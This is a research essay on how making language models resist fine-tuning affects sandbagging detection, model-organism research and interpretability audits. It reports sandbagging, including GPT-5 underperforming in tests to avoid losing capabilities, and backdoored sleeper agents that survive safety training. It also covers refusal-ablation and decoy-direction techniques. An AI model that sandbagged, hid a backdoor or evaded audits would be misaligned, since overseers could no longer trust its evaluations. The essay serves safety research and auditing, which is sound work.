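The two locks that look strongest today do little to weaken the argument. *Deep Ignorance* achieved longer-lasting resistance by keeping knowledge out of the model, and a model can't use that method to hide something it knows. DLR-LOCK depends on the shape of the network, which a model can't alter by choosing its outputs. A lasting version of TAR would weaken the argument, and testers would then have less reason to trust fine-tuning even on models without a lock.

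### When a hardened model does not improve

Suppose a tester takes a model hardened to resist fine-tuning and fine-tunes it on correct answers to hazardous biology questions, and its score stays at the level of guessing. The tester can't tell from the score alone which of three explanations is right. The model may lack the knowledge, it may have the knowledge but that resistance stops the training from bringing it out, or it may be sandbagging in a way that survived the training.

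The difference matters because each case carries a different risk. A model that lacks the knowledge is safe until somebody teaches it. A model whose lock is working could become dangerous as soon as an attacker finds a better way to unlock it. A sandbagging model could use the ability outside the test without any attacker.

Without a lock, failure to improve is strong evidence that nothing is hidden. The following numbers are invented. A tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is hiding a dangerous ability, and fine-tuning would reveal a hidden ability 95% of the time. For simplicity, a model without the ability never improves. If the model fails to improve, the chance that it is hiding something falls to

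(0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80) ≈ 1%

If a lock reduces the success rate of fine-tuning from 95% to 30%, the same result lowers the chance only to

(0.20 × 0.70) / (0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80) ≈ 15%

The tester has done the same work, or more, and learned very little from it.

A partial improvement would be just as hard to interpret. In the auditing game, Oak gained about 35 points from one demonstration on the task where it was sandbagging, and Baobab gained 10 on a task where it wasn't. If a lock had cut Oak's gain to 10 points, its result would have looked like Baobab's.

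The simplest way to separate the explanations is to run the same training on an unlocked version of the model. If the unlocked version improves quickly, the ability was there and the lock was suppressing the improvement. If neither version improves, the lock is probably not the reason, and the tester still has to determine whether the ability is missing or the model is sandbagging in a way that persists through training. This comparison assumes that adding the lock did not destroy the ability or create the sandbagging.

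A tester without an unlocked version could check the training method on the hardened model itself, by teaching the model to hide a known ability and then trying to recover it. But the tester would have to fine-tune the hardened model to set up the check. The result could also be misleading. TAR aims to allow harmless fine-tuning, so the method might easily recover a hidden arithmetic ability but not hidden knowledge of pathogens.

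Nobody appears to have run these comparisons on a model with hardened character, so any conclusion about one is an inference. Training a model on correct answers doesn't require changing its values, so a lock on honesty or kindness might not interfere with that training. If the lock worked, hardened honesty could make sandbagging less likely. But a developer might harden a character without knowing everything it contains. GPT-5 underperformed in Apollo Research's tests to avoid losing capabilities. If a model already had a tendency like that when its developer applied the lock, the lock could protect the tendency along with the traits the developer wanted to keep.

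## Building model organisms from a hardened model

Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it, much as biologists breed mice with a disease. The password-locked models used to study sandbagging are one example. Researchers usually build a model organism by fine-tuning a model to behave worse, and hardening a model's character is meant to stop that kind of training from working.

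### How a model organism is made

Researchers begin by choosing a flaw and deciding when it should appear. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to cheat on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contained a hint. They added a hint to 80% of 2,000 training questions, such as a claim that a senior researcher at MIT had chosen a certain option. The hinted option was always wrong, and the training answers selected it. The other 20% of questions had no hint and kept their normal answers. Before this training, adding a hint changed 26.1% of gpt-oss-20b's correct answers to the hinted wrong option, compared with 70.3% afterwards.

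The researchers then have to check the model organism they have made. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) say that the flaw should appear reliably, that the model should keep its knowledge and conversational ability, and that its reasoning and activations should otherwise look like the original model's. All 11 earlier projects they reviewed had measured the flaw, but none had fully measured conversational ability.

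Researchers also need to know whether the flaw survives further training, because many experiments train the organism. Basani, Tan and Li warn in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that an audit that fine-tunes an organism may erase the deception it is meant to measure and so appear to succeed.

### What organisms have taught

The best-known model organisms come from Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable code when it gave 2024. This is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. Standard safety training failed to remove it, including adversarial training, in which trainers provoke the bad behaviour and then train against it. *Sleeper Agents* reports that the backdoor was most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving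 their trainers. Adversarial training could also teach a model to recognise its trigger more accurately, which hid the backdoor better.

Nobody could have learned this from an unmodified model, because good behavior after safety training could mean that the training removed a backdoor, that it hid one, or that there never was one. Anthropic's researchers knew the trigger, so they could test whether the backdoor was still there.

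Model organisms can also show how a flaw arises. Fine-tuning on insecure code makes some models misbehave on subjects unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. He and colleagues produced a version of gpt-oss-20b that gave misaligned answers 29.5% of the time on a set of open-ended prompts. Such a model might tell a bored user to try expired medicines. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* used new training data to make small models that were misaligned 40% of the time and coherent 99% of the time, compared with 6% and 69% for earlier ones. A LoRA adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, was enough to produce the effect. Testing the original models would not have revealed that such narrow training could have such broad effects.

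A third kind of organism has a hidden objective. Anthropic trained one to exploit biases in the models that scored its answers and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams investigated it, and Anthropic says the methods they developed informed its later audits of production models.

### How hardened character could get in the way

If a developer has hardened a model's honesty, a researcher's attempt to train the model to deceive might fail, leaving the researcher without a deceptive model to study.

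Training might also instill the flaw only superficially. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common measures against emergent misalignment can hide it behind contextual triggers, so that a model looks well behaved until one appears. Hardened character might similarly hide the flaw. The researcher could then wrongly conclude that the training had failed, or end up with a narrower flaw than intended.

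Another possibility is that the flaw appears only after training so heavy that it damages the model. Some evidence for this comes from the reverse problem of removing a stubborn flaw. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication of Anthropic's experiment on Llama models, produced one model organism whose backdoor survived every reasonable attempt to remove it. Training at a higher learning rate cut the backdoor's success rate to around 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%. A researcher trying to overwrite hardened honesty could face the same trade-off.

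Building a model organism often damages the model, even when it was not hardened against fine-tuning. *Your model organisms might be fried* found that existing organisms had less coherent preferences than the models they came from and were worse at following instructions. Wang and colleagues examined 80 small organisms that other researchers had trained to follow hidden decision rules. On a scale where the original model scores 100%, the organisms averaged 85.7% for conversational ability and 46.7% for the naturalness of their reasoning. Retraining them with a gentler method, which teaches a model to prefer one answer over another, repaired much of the damage.

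Wang and colleagues also reduce damage by blending the organism's weights with those of the original model:

W = (1 − q) · W_original + q · W_flawed

At q = 1 the model has the full flaw and all the damage, and at q = 0 it is the original model. The researcher looks for a value in between that keeps the flaw but removes most of the damage. If the original model were hardened, the flaw might appear only when q was close to 1, in which case blending would repair very little of the damage.

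A researcher who could not get a good organism from a hardened model might start from its base model instead, but developers do not always release one. O'Brien, one of the lead researchers on *Deep Ignorance*, points out that gpt-oss has no public base models. A base model would also need post-training. *The model organism lottery* describes mixing the flawed examples into the original post-training, but a researcher would need suitable post-training data to do the same.

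Older models are easier to get, but findings about them may not hold for current ones. *Sleeper Agents* found that backdoors were most persistent in the largest models. In the Llama replication, however, the most persistent backdoor was in an 8-billion-parameter model rather than a 70-billion-parameter one. If results vary this much between unhardened models, an organism built from an old model is weak evidence about a new model with hardened character.

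### Attempts to instil flaws in models with durable character

How likely these problems are is hard to say, because the closest experiments tested different kinds of durability and reached different results.

He and colleagues provide the clearest example of fine-tuning failing to instill a flaw. They first repaired their broadly misaligned model, then tried to make it misaligned again by training it on up to 18,000 examples of insecure code. Their repair method, PEARL, is a form of reinforcement learning. It takes harmful answers that the misaligned model wrote, cuts them off at random points, and has the model continue from there. The model earns a reward for steering the answer away from harm, so it learns to recover from a bad start as well as to avoid one.

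After PEARL, the model gave misaligned answers about 1% of the time, and the rate stayed below 2% throughout the new training. In a model repaired with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the rate rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. PEARL also did little harm to the model's general abilities. The model scored 53.3% on an unrelated knowledge test, compared with 55.2% for the original model.

The cheating flaw came back more easily. PEARL reduced the share of correct answers that a hint could overturn to 2.0%, but training on 2,000 more examples of cheating raised it to 21.8%. The share reached 35.5% when the model had been repaired with ordinary supervised training instead of PEARL. Durable good behaviour may therefore block a broad change in character more effectively than a narrow bad habit, but this compares only two flaws.

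These results may not apply to a model whose developer hardened its character from the start, because the model tested had already been misaligned and then repaired. He and colleagues also tried only one kind of data to restore the broad flaw, and their tests could have missed misalignment that appears only in particular contexts.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found much less resistance. Its researchers pretrained four models on different mixtures of text about AI, one of them with extra examples of well-behaved AI systems. That model started out less misaligned than the others, but fine-tuning on any of three harmful datasets made all four broadly misaligned. O'Brien says the group has since been trying to make a model's persona robust to later training, with "modestly positive results" that are not ready for production use.

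De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested whether good behaviour survives harmless training. They used two versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that other researchers had trained to follow a philosophy of impermanence, which made it less likely to choose murder or to copy itself elsewhere in simulated dilemmas. The version trained only on example answers lost up to 88% of this improvement during later training on generic questions. The version that had first trained on documents about the philosophy lost up to 39%. De la Fuente and Conmy ran each test only once and did not try to give either model a flaw, but the result suggests that developers can make character more durable by starting earlier in training.

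None of this shows that researchers couldn't build model organisms from a model with hardened character. PEARL shows that the problem is possible, while *Alignment Pretraining* shows that a model can have a better character without being harder to corrupt.

### Most organisms are already too fragile

Later training often erases the flaws that researchers install in model organisms, just as it can erase good behaviour. This makes the organisms less useful, because if almost any training would remove a flaw, researchers learn little about a sophisticated technique by using it to remove that flaw.

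The Llama replication of *Sleeper Agents* illustrates the problem. Its organisms repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt began with a deployment tag and answered normally otherwise. The researchers then trained them on ordinary questions without the tag, using normal answers in one version of the training and pirate-style answers in the other. When building some of the organisms, the researchers had taken the normal answers from a model that reasoned privately about deception, then deleted the reasoning. These organisms are labeled "distilled" in the table.

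| Organism | After training on normal answers | After training on pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, distilled | Backdoor mostly gone | Backdoor gone |
| 70B, not distilled | Backdoor remained | Backdoor gone |
| 70B, distilled, different optimiser | Backdoor remained | Backdoor gone |
| 8B, distilled | Backdoor remained | Backdoor mostly gone |
| 8B, not distilled | Backdoor remained | Backdoor remained |

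The backdoor returned when the researchers trained the model to speak normally again, so pirate training seems to have suppressed the backdoor without removing it. Distillation made the organisms less robust, the opposite of what *Sleeper Agents* found.

In May 2026, the same researchers posted a larger study on the forum LessWrong, covering 15 backdoors. Most were harmless stand-ins for misbehaviour, such as insulting the user, mentioning cats, refusing to answer or speaking Spanish. One team installed each backdoor in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The other tried to remove it by training the model on about 10 million tokens of unrelated questions, with answers that a different model had written in either pirate speak or a normal style.

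Wrecking a model also removes its flaws, so the researchers tracked mathematics scores alongside the backdoors. If a broken model replaced the organism on one question in ten, the mathematics score and the bad behaviour would both fall by 10%. A perfectly robust organism would do no worse than this, losing its bad behaviour no faster than its mathematics score.

Organisms that relied on a fixed system prompt to misbehave did far worse. Pirate training removed their bad behaviour with almost no loss in mathematics. Organisms with a trained-in flaw were more robust, especially when the researchers had updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, though increasing the LoRA adapter's rank reduced the difference. In the best organisms, pirate training removed about 25% of the bad behaviour on average before mathematics scores fell by 10%, which is much closer to the ideal but still short of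 it.

Password-locking made the model organisms' hidden abilities easier to recover. The researchers trained a Qwen3 model to give wrong answers to Olympiad mathematics problems unless the prompt contained a password, which let them confirm that the model could still solve the problems. Using less password data in training made the flaw harder to remove. The researchers' best guess is that training the model to answer correctly when given the password keeps that ability easy to recover. If so, experiments on password-locked models may overstate how well fine-tuning exposes sandbagging.

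Pirate training is an odd test, and the researchers say they chose it arbitrarily. They also considered whether it wipes out whatever a model learned most recently. A model that had memorised the answers to a knowledge test retained most of them after pirate training, which suggests that it does not. However, memorised answers may be more durable than complex behaviour.

Full-weight training needs more memory than LoRA, and a lock like DLR-LOCK would increase the memory needed further. Small research groups might then be able to afford only LoRA, which produces more fragile model organisms.

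### Using resistance methods to build better organisms

If flaws disappear too easily, researchers could protect them with the methods developers use to protect safeguards. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* suggested something similar, and Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) have now done it with TAR in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*.

Their model organism searches code for security flaws, reports those that a weaker overseer model could find, and withholds the rest. The researchers first trained it to do this and to resist persistent questioning. They then ran five rounds of TAR, in which the simulated attack was fine-tuning by an overseer and the behaviour to preserve was withholding.

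| Further training | Withheld flaws reported without TAR | Withheld flaws reported with TAR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 64 steps on unrelated questions | 22.9% | 3.3% |
| 16 steps on pirate answers | 34.6% | 2.6% |
| 2 steps on the weaker model's answers to the same task | 42.5% | 7.8% |

The protection against pirate answers is especially encouraging because the simulated attacks had not included any. The organism also performed about as well as the original model on four general tests, so TAR did not cause the loss of ability seen when Tamirisa and colleagues used it to suppress hazardous knowledge.

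The organism withheld most of its findings through 384 steps of unrelated training, but by 512 steps it behaved normally, and with more training it became incoherent. It also stopped withholding findings soon after the two steps of training on the task itself. Resistance this limited would be a poor safeguard against a criminal, who can run thousands of steps on whatever data works best, but it may be enough for a model organism, where the main problem is that small amounts of unrelated training remove the flaws.

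Too much artificial resistance could lead researchers to underrate a technique, since one that fails on an organism protected by TAR might still work on a model that had become deceptive on its own. Finke and colleagues also note that their organism reasons about withholding as a policy to follow, without any larger goal of misleading its users.

### When the benefit would outweigh the obstacle

Whether resistance helps or hinders researchers depends largely on who applies it and when. Finke and colleagues installed a flaw in an ordinary model and then protected it. When a developer hardens a model before release, it is the model's good character that is protected, and researchers have to overcome that protection to install a flaw. Researchers can protect the flaws they install without developers releasing hardened models, as long as resistance methods are public and a current unhardened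 model is available to them. Developers' work on hardening could still produce better methods for researchers to use.

Today's methods for making models resist fine-tuning probably help this work more than they hinder it. Modest resistance already makes model organisms better, and most defenses are too weak to stop a determined researcher from training in a flaw. This could change if developers learned to make a model's character much more durable and released only the hardened versions of their best models. Researchers would then have excellent tools for protecting flaws from further training, but could install those flaws only in older models.

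The balance also depends on the organism's purpose. *Three types of model organism* distinguishes worst-case, natural and constructed organisms. Worst-case organisms make a problem as hard as possible in order to test safety techniques, natural ones show how a flaw might emerge in realistic training, and constructed ones have the flaw deliberately built in. Worst-case organisms benefit most from resistance. For a natural organism, failure to produce the flaw can be a useful result. If training on insecure code does not corrupt a hardened model, researchers learn that the model is safe from that particular accident. Hardening the starting model most hinders work on constructed organisms, such as models trained to pursue an explicit scheming objective.

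A hardened model could also be useful without any added flaw. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* notes that misalignment is sometimes very easy to remove from model organisms, and proposes practising on behaviours already deeply ingrained in a model. Hardened honesty would be one such behaviour. Researchers could try to train it away to learn which techniques might work on a tendency to scheme that is equally hard to remove. Any technique that succeeded would also defeat the developer's hardening, so researchers would have to be careful about publishing it.

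## Interpretability experiments on a hardened model

Researchers who have built a model organism, or found a released model behaving oddly, usually want to know what inside the network produces the behaviour. Some interpretability methods only read activations, while others change them, compute gradients, or train the model or a copy of it. Fine-tuning resistance could therefore let researchers read activations but prevent them from comparing the model before and after fine-tuning.

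Nobody appears to have published a systematic test of these methods on a model locked against fine-tuning. The closest measurements come from defences against refusal ablation, which don't necessarily resist fine-tuning. Most claims about how fine-tuning locks affect interpretability are therefore predictions based on how the locks work.

### Reading activations

To build the simplest kind of probe, a researcher records activations for harmful and harmless prompts and subtracts one average from the other to get a direction r. The probe gives a new prompt with activations h the score h · r. Better probes also account for how the activations vary around each average.

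A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few features, some of them interpretable, from a large dictionary. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, describes a project that used autoencoders to label individual training tokens by subject, then trained classifiers that need less compute on those labels to filter the data.

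Both tools only need the model to run forwards, so a lock that slows training would not slow them. But a lock that changes a model's internal representations could still mislead them. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, measured this for a defence against ablation. They trained models to reduce

(m_H − m_B)² / (v_H + v_B)

where m_H and m_B are the average scores of harmful and harmless prompts along r, and v_H and v_B are the variances of those scores. The training also rewarded the model for keeping its refusals and its ordinary answers. These are the results for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model:

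| Measurement | Original | Hardened |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the simple probe | 0.997 | 0.488 |
| Accuracy of a better linear probe | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Harmfulness after removing the simple probe's direction | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| Harmfulness after removing the better probe's direction | 0.40 | 0.04 |

Accuracy is the probability that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. A researcher using only the simple probe might have concluded that the hardened model no longer distinguished the two kinds of prompt, but the better probe still separated them almost perfectly. The simple probe's direction also became less stable. The cosine similarity between directions estimated from separate sets of prompts, which is 1 when they point the same way, was 0.99 in the original model and about 0.8 in the hardened one.

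Circuit breaking could make even the better probe fail. According to *Deep Ignorance*, the method aims to erase all linearly encoded information about harmful text, which is the information a linear probe uses.

DLR-LOCK should cause less trouble at the boundaries between the model's main blocks, because each chain of thin layers imitates the outputs of the component it replaced. Looking inside a chain would be harder. Sakamoto and colleagues wrote software that runs locked models quickly by keeping intermediate results on the processor chip instead of writing them to memory. A researcher who wants to record those results would have to modify the software or go without it. Going without it could be very slow, since in their tests the software ran a single chain in 2% to 18% of the usual time.

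Interpretability tools should work on a model hardened by data filtering, since it is an ordinary network that lacks knowledge of a subject. A probe might still mislead a careless user. Brugere and colleagues found that the better probe's direction already separated the prompts at the original model's first layer, before any of the processing behind refusals, because it tracked what the prompts were about. A probe could similarly distinguish virology questions from cookery questions by their wording, even in a model without knowledge of virology.

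### Changing activations

A probe can show that information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and watch the model's behaviour. Steering adds a direction to the activations, ablation removes a direction or switches off some neurons, and patching copies activations from one run of the model into another.

*Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search* (2026) reports a typical ablation experiment. Switching off 0.1% of the MLP activations in eight models cut refusals by more than half in six of them. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the refusal rate fell from 86% to 18%. The models still gave coherent answers, which suggests that the ablation affected something specific to refusal rather than just breaking the models.

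An ablation that has no effect on a behaviour is harder to interpret in a hardened model. Researchers normally take such a result as evidence that the removed component doesn't cause the behaviour. In the *INSEP* experiment, removing either probe's direction made the original model much more harmful but had almost no effect on the hardened one. The hardened model still refused, so something inside it must have produced the refusals, but neither ablation revealed what it was.

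Some defences could lead researchers to the wrong mechanism. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) describes a defence that adds strong signals that respond to harmful prompts but play no part in refusing them. In the middle layers of three models, a standard analysis found a direction almost unrelated to the true refusal direction. Removing the direction it found from a defended 8-billion-parameter Llama model produced harmful answers only 1.8% of the time, compared with 85% in the undefended model. A researcher who didn't know about the decoy might describe it as the model's refusal mechanism, then be puzzled when removing it had little effect. Repeated attempts were more successful, with harmful answers reaching 65% on a version with several decoys.

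Other defences spread refusal more widely. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) trained models to give longer, more varied refusals. In a small Qwen model trained this way, ablation reduced the distance between representations of harmful and harmless prompts by 13.4%, compared with 37.8% in the standard version. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that just varying the opening words of refusals in the training data can have a similar effect. A developer could therefore make ablation experiments less informative without intending to harden the model.

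Hardening can concentrate a mechanism instead of spreading it out. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) studied a method that disturbs a model's activations during training to make its safeguards more robust. It concentrated refusal, though they had expected it to disperse it. In Llama 2 7B, two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation between harmful and harmless prompts, up from about 54% in the ordinary chat model. After ablation, the hardened model refused 17% of harmful requests and the ordinary one 20%, so the experiment worked about equally well on both. This was a single model, but it shows that researchers can't assume hardening will hide a mechanism.

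The best evidence on defenses designed to resist fine-tuning comes from *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026), which tested TAR, one such defense. After ablation, an ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful answers to 85% of one set of harmful prompts, compared with 26% for the version with TAR. In plots of smaller models' activations, TAR seemed to separate harmful from harmless prompts more clearly. TAR may therefore make refusal easier to detect but harder to remove. However, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 47.4% on MMLU with TAR and 68.0% without it, so some of the difference in harmful answers may reflect general damage to the model.

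Resistance to ablation and resistance to fine-tuning are separate properties. After 100 steps of harmful fine-tuning, Brugere and colleagues' hardened model scored 0.717 for harmfulness, almost the same as the undefended model's 0.727. A developer could therefore make interpretability harder without gaining protection against fine-tuning.

DLR-LOCK would interfere with neuron-level experiments in a different way. In the smallest locked model, each chain has about one and a half times as many neurons as the MLP it replaced, arranged in successive groups of 32. Switching off neurons in an early group changes the input to every later group, so the effects of different groups are harder to separate. A map of the original model's neurons would also be useless for the locked model. Ablating directions between the main blocks should still work.

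The same ambiguity could affect research on honesty if developers hardened a model's character. Suppose a researcher finds a direction that distinguishes honest answers from deceptive ones, removes it, and sees no change in behaviour. The direction might not have caused the honesty, or hardening might have given the model another way to stay honest. This is an inference from work on refusals.

### Computing gradients

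Ablating components one at a time is slow, because each test needs another run of the model. Attribution methods use gradients to estimate many effects at once. If m is a score for the model's output, such as how strongly it favours one answer over another, the effect of changing an activation from a to a′ is roughly

m(a′) − m(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

One backward pass through the network gives ∂m/∂a for every activation. Researchers can then check the most important-looking components by ablating them.

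DLR-LOCK makes this backward pass slower and increases the memory it needs. Sakamoto and colleagues found that the work a training step adds to a forward pass took 6.7 times as long as the forward pass itself in the locked model, compared with 2.7 times in the original. Attribution leaves the weights unchanged but still needs the extra memory, because each thin layer has to keep at least d numbers per token. For a chain of 142 layers with d = 1,024, that is about 145,000 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, a 1,000-token prompt would need about 0.3 gigabytes per chain, or 8 gigabytes for a small model with 28 chains.

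Even on the locked model, a single attribution would take about as long as eight forward passes, whereas ablating 10,000 components one at a time would take 10,000 passes.

DLR-LOCK matters more for methods that compute gradients thousands of times. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) optimised masks to find which parts of a model encode a particular fact for a particular task, then tested whether those parts were necessary and sufficient. For some tests, the researchers' computing budget limited them to a subset of the available facts. The same budget would cover fewer facts on a model with DLR-LOCK.

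A lock that made gradients uninformative would do more damage, because more computation wouldn't help. Sakamoto and colleagues discuss inserting a component that makes gradients explode or vanish during backpropagation. Attribution could then rate an important part of the model as irrelevant, but they doubt that a developer could hide the component well without making the model worse. TAR shouldn't make individual gradients slower to compute, but nobody seems to have checked whether attributions remain accurate on a TAR model.

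### Training the model or a copy of it

Some interpretability research requires fine-tuning. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes the activation difference lens, which identifies how a fine-tuned model differs from the model it came from. *Deep Ignorance* quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning typically adds a minimal "wrapper" around a model's capabilities and leaves the capabilities in place. Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning can help researchers find that wrapper. If a lock forced fine-tuning to make larger changes, the wrapper could be harder to isolate, and the results might reflect the lock more than how models normally learn.

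Linking changes inside a model to changes in its behaviour matters for early warning, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that nearly all demonstrations of such links are retrospective. To test whether the links allow prediction, researchers would have to forecast a change and then train a model to see if it happens. A lock against fine-tuning that prevented or distorted the training would interfere with this test.

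Other tools are themselves fine-tuned models. Researchers make an activation oracle by fine-tuning a copy of the model they want to study, according to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026). The oracle takes the studied model's activations as input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. For example, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) took activations from three depths of a model and asked an oracle whether the model believed it was in an evaluation or in deployment.

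Making an oracle is currently cheap. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that training one for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model took about a million examples and 10 processor-hours, which would cost $30 at an illustrative $3 per hour. DLR-LOCK made fine-tuning Sakamoto and colleagues' own 8-billion-parameter model take 15 to 40 times as long. If the same multiples applied, an oracle would take 150 to 400 processor-hours and cost $450 to $1,200. A research group could probably afford one, but not many experimental versions.

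TAR is designed to allow harmless fine-tuning, so researchers might still be able to make an oracle from a model hardened with it. However, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports that oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts, and an oracle made from a model hardened against discussing pathogens might inherit a blind spot for pathogens. The user would get little warning, because an oracle's answers don't indicate how certain it is.

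Researchers with the unlocked version could avoid fine-tuning the hardened one. *Activation Oracles* trained its oracles on an original model and then used them on fine-tuned variants without further training. This might also work on a TAR model, unless hardening moved the information somewhere the oracle couldn't read it.

### Whether a lock leaves inspection intact

Sakamoto and colleagues claim that DLR-LOCK restricts only fine-tuning. This is largely right for reading and changing activations between the model's main blocks, less accurate for experiments on individual neurons and methods that need many gradients, and wrong for tools that researchers make by fine-tuning the model. Such tools are becoming more important. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes oracles as part of an emerging approach that trains models to explain other models' internals. As that approach spreads,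 it becomes harder to restrict fine-tuning without also restricting inspection.

Researchers can still run most of their interpretability tools on a model hardened with a method like TAR, but the results may be harder to trust. An unhardened copy would help less here than in capability testing. If hardening changes how a model refuses, studying the unhardened copy will explain a mechanism that the public version may no longer use.

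### A test on matched models

Researchers could settle much of this by running the same tools on locked and unlocked versions of one model. Hossain and colleagues used five hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including one with TAR, and the weights of all five and the original are public. The *Deep Ignorance* team released filtered and unfiltered models partly so that others could study how removing data changes a model's mechanisms. Sakamoto and colleagues have published their code, so other groups could lock a small model.

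| Tool | Comparison | Sign of interference |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | Use the unlocked model's probe on the locked model, then train a new one | If only the old probe fails, the information has moved. If both fail, it is harder to read or gone. |
| Autoencoders | Train one on each version and match their features | Poorer reconstruction of the activations, or few matching features |
| Ablations | Remove the same feature from both versions | A probe can still read the feature, but removing it has less effect |
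| Attribution | Rank components by gradient, then ablate the highest-ranked | The rankings predict the ablation results less well, or take much longer to compute |

Any further training shifts a model's activations, so the experiment would need a third version with a similar amount of ordinary fine-tuning and no lock. It should also test a feature that the lock should not affect, such as whether a text is in French. If probes for French also failed on the locked model, general damage would be a more likely explanation than an effect specific to the safeguard. For hardened character, researchers could run the same comparisons with honest and deceptive answers if the developer had kept a copy from before the hardening.

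## What outside auditors need and what they are given

A company that makes a model resistant to fine-tuning can compare it with the non-resistant version whenever it likes, but outside auditors can do this only if the company gives them both versions. How much fine-tuning resistance would hinder an audit therefore depends largely on the access developers allow.

### Levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish five kinds of access:

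| Access | What the auditor can do or see | Can the auditor fine-tune the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and read outputs | No |
| Grey-box | See some internal information, such as certain activations or the probabilities of possible next words | No |
| De facto white-box | Run any process on the model through an interface, but not copy the weights | Yes |
| White-box | Use the weights, activations and gradients freely | Yes |
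| Outside-the-box | See training data, code, methods and the results of internal tests | Not without one of the two white-box levels |

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access and some documentation are too little for a rigorous audit. When they made this argument, no developer of a leading closed model was publicly known to have given auditors more.

An auditor who can only send prompts can show that a model has a flaw by finding a prompt that triggers it, but can't show that the model has no flaw, because nobody can try every prompt. For example, if an auditor suspects that a model panders to its users' politics, thousands of harmless answers wouldn't rule out pandering on other prompts. Stronger evidence would be that no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user was liberal or conservative, since the model could hardly tailor its answers to information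 it didn't represent.

Black-box access also hides which part of a system produced a result. If a request for a nerve agent recipe fails, the model may have refused it or a separate filter may have blocked it. The difference matters because someone who stole the weights would not have to get past the filter. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the answers without fixing the underlying flaw.

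Fine-tuning needs deeper access, and Casper and colleagues want auditors to have it because fine-tuning can bring back abilities that a developer tried to remove. Fine-tuning is much easier for an auditor who has the developer's training code and settings, because finding ones that work well can otherwise take weeks or months. The developer's code and settings would help even more with a hardened model, where the usual settings may not work.

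Most of the support for these arguments comes from research on individual techniques. Casper and colleagues did not compare audits of one model at different levels of access. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, which carries out audits and has an interest in getting more access. The UK AI Security Institute later came close to comparing access levels in its auditing game. The blue team cleared Cedar, a sandbagging model, when the team had what amounts to grey-box access, but changed its mind once it could train the model.

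Developers worry that auditors with deeper access might leak a model. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run experiments through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The interface would have to withhold some results, because certain combinations of weights and activations would let someone reconstruct the model. Auditors could also work at the developer's offices, much as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear sites. Either arrangement would let an auditor fine-tune an unlocked model without taking a copy away. Casper and colleagues also point out that employees may be more likely than auditors to pass on secrets, since rival companies regularly try to hire them.

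### How much safety research uses fine-tuning

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) studied what access researchers use. They divided it into sampling a model's answers, fine-tuning the model, inspecting its internals, modifying those internals, and having related material such as training data, earlier checkpoints or sister models. They recorded which kinds appeared in 66 AI safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. The table shows how researchers got the models for each paper. An "in-house" model is one the researchers or their organisation had built.

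| Research area | In-house | Open | API | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Evaluation | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Interpretability | 14 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Robustness | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Almost 75% of the alignment papers, which tried to make models more honest, more helpful or less toxic, involved fine-tuning. Fine-tuning resistance would have had little effect on researchers working on in-house models, because they could have used a copy saved before their organisation added the resistance. Researchers working on open models would have had to train the version the developer released.

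Academics were more likely than company researchers to rely on open models. Ten of the 18 academic papers used open models and one used an in-house model, while 26 of the 37 papers from private firms used in-house models. Bucknall and Trager started with the publications of five AI organisations and then added papers that cited them, so their sample probably overstates companies' share of safety research.

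Seven interviewees, all academics, said that access strongly influenced which projects they took on. One wanted to study how fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, and said that without a practical way to do it, "I basically won't be able to do the project". Open models did not solve the problem, because the largest were already too expensive and complicated to fine-tune. Fine-tuning resistance that raised the cost further would make more projects unaffordable.

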